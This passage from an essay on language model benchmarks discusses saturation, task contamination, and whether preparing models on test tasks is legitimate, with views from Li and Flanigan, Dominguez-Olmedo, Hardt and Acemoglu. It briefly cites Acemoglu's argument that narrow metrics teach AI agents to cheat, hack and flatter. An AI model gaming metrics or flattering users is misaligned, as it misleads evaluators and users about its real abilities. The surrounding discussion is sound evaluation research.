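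Saturation is also a poor measure of contamination. Models may all do well because they have mastered the task, which Akhtar and colleagues count as real progress. The top five can also cluster at a low score because none can do the task. The comparison therefore fits the idea that practice makes even secret benchmarks less useful, but is weak evidence for it.

Akhtar and colleagues' finding about benchmark age bears more directly on task practice. Of the benchmarks up to two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old. The researchers think that developers gradually adapt to any fixed format, even if nothing leaks. However, the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard, and they acknowledge that they cannot identify its cause. Their advice to designers includes refreshing the questions regularly, rotating hidden subsets and deciding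 in advance when to retire a benchmark. The same reasoning would also support changing the format regularly.

### Is preparation a fault?

Researchers who agree on these facts still disagree about whether anyone has done something wrong when a model was trained on a task before being tested on it. Li and Flanigan argue that task contamination invalidates the claim a zero-shot or few-shot score is meant to support, even if the model is useful and its developer acted honestly.

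Tuning every model on the task before the test makes the comparison fair, but the result no longer shows how a model will handle an unforeseen task. Measuring that still requires a test the model has not been prepared for.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard this practice as legitimate, or at least impossible to prevent. Developers compete for high scores, so what they know about a test will influence how they train. Outsiders usually cannot see the training data, and methods for detecting what a model has seen work only some of the time. A ban would therefore be almost impossible to enforce and would mainly hurt the developers who obeyed it.

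Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare differences in how models are prepared for a test to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude at home were better prepared. The organisers did not prohibit training at natural altitude, and athletes came to regard it as an excellent way to train. The researchers conclude that evaluators should likewise allow preparation, and should give every model the same preparation before the test.

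The analogy supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The organisers allowed altitude training but did not send every runner to the same camp. Developers of language models are already free to prepare as they like, which is why their scores are hard to compare. Athletes later became enthusiastic about altitude training, which also suggests that preparation can make a competitor better in general. If so, an evaluator who equalises preparation removes a real difference.

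Hardt argues for equal preparation mainly from the history of benchmarks. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he explains that a traditional benchmark came with a fixed training set and a test set. Absolute scores on ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark that dominated the 2010s, did not carry over to other datasets, but the ranking of models did. He therefore considers rankings the main scientific product of benchmarks. Language models lack a common training set because each trains on different and often unknown data. Tuning every model on the same examples partly restores one.

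The essay poses a choice between a worse student who prepared more for an exam and a better student who prepared less. Anyone who prefers the better student has to adjust for preparation. Quanta Magazine's October 2026 interview, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, introduces Hardt as a critic who believes benchmarks are fundamentally broken but repairable. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" because researchers put their test sets online against statisticians' advice and the field advanced anyway.

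The opposing view is that preparation and ability are largely the same thing for a language model. People want models that summarise reports, fix programs and check contracts, and developers produce such models by training them on summaries, programs and contracts. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge the force of this argument. Predicting the next word is quite different from answering a question, and much of the work on language models is meant to close that gap. A developer who kept every common task out of training would protect an experiment but give users a worse model. On this view, a high score after broad practice accurately reflects what the model can do.

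The economist Daron Acemoglu disputes that training on every task is harmless. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), he argues that companies retrain the weights of entire models for each new task, and that this can distort overall performance in ways nobody can foresee. He would prefer separate models for well-defined areas such as legal work, and simpler measures that are harder to game. He objects to putting all the practice into one general model, but his argument doesn't count against practice itself, since a model built only for legal work would need even more of it.

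Experiments on whether task training makes a model generally better have had mixed results. Training on command-line tasks improved Zou and colleagues' agent on all 12 benchmarks they tried, while practice on murder mysteries helped Olmo 3 little with other detective puzzles. Some preparation is therefore learning and some is cramming. For short questions with fixed answers, the 61-model study suggests that much of the preparation was cramming, because a modest amount of tuning removed about half of the disagreement between benchmarks.

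That result leaves Li and Flanigan's question open. Zhang and colleagues tuned each model for a benchmark and tested it on that same benchmark, and they showed that models which do well after being tuned for one task also tend to do well after being tuned for another. A researcher could check whether those models are also better at tasks they have not been tuned for by holding out one of the 24 benchmarks, tuning every model on the others except any that test a similar skill, and then testing it on the held-out benchmark. Even then, the models' pretraining data might contain examples of the held-out task.
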